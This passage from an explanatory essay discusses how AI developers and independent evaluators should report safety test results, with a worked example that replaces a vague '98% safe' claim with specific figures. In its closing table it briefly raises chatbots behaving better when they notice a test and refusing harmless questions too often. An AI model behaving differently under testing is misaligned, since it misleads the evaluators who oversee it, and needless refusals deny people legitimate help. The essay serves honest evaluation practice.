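Anthropic has begun something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its own risk assessments. Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about whatever remains secret, which is an improvement if METR is independent and sees enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify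 or falsify developers' specific safety claims. They can do this only if developers say what evidence would count against each claim.

A report should give the reason for each omission, because protecting the public from attackers is a stronger reason for secrecy than protecting a company from competitors. Anthropic withholds commercially sensitive information, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions both to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's defences. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version, but most of those readers work for the company.

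Most of the information recommended in the guides would be of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a test had 1,000 requests, or that the safeguards were on, doesn't help anyone get past the safeguards. Judge errors may be an exception, because if a developer uses the same model as a judge and as a filter, publishing the topics on which it misses most failures would show attackers where to try.

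The other worry is that developers will train their models to pass a published test. Bean and colleagues think test questions are likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. They also warn that years of work on one popular benchmark produce methods suited specifically to that benchmark. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, the mathematics test, probably because they had seen some of the originals.

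Evaluators can deal with much of this by publishing the method and keeping some questions private, as Bean and colleagues and the network advise. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, the public score is probably inflated.

Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests were harmful. STREAM's requirement of one example item is a weak substitute, because the developer can choose a good one. Only one of the ten political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined was a clear violation, and printing that one would have made the whole set look sound. Evaluators could instead publish a random sample of the questions after each round of testing and replace the published ones with new ones.

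### Rewriting "98% safe"

For any safety result, Batalis suggests asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. Someone who reads that a chatbot is "98% safe" can't answer either question, because the 98% could be a share of requests, an average of several benchmarks or the opinion of a panel.

Suppose the figure came from a test of whether a chatbot helps with fraud. The developer could write this instead:

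> In November 2026, we sent 1,000 English requests for help with fraud to version 2.1 of the chatbot, with its standard filters on. We had drawn the requests at random from a private pool of 20,000, and we sent each one once. Two people read every response and found that 20 (2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%) broke the fraud rules in our published policy.

The word "safe" has gone, because the test measured only how often the chatbot broke one set of rules. To support a broader claim, the developer would have to add more information. The figures here are invented too:

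| What a reader may ask | What the developer could add |
|---|---|
| What if someone gets past the filters? | With the filters off, 310 of the same 1,000 requests produced a violation. |
| Does the chatbot refuse too much? | It refused 45 of 1,000 harmless questions about banking and scams. |
| Did it behave well because it noticed the test? | We rewrote 200 of the requests to look more like real customers' messages. Violations rose from 4 to 6, too few to show a difference. |
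| What did the test leave out? | Long conversations, other languages, deliberate attacks on the filters and every harm except fraud. |
| What result would have stopped the release? | Before testing, we decided not to release the chatbot if the upper end of the interval was above 5%. |

With the last row, the developer can say that the chatbot met its limit for fraud. A reader can still object that 5% is too high given how many such requests the chatbot receives.
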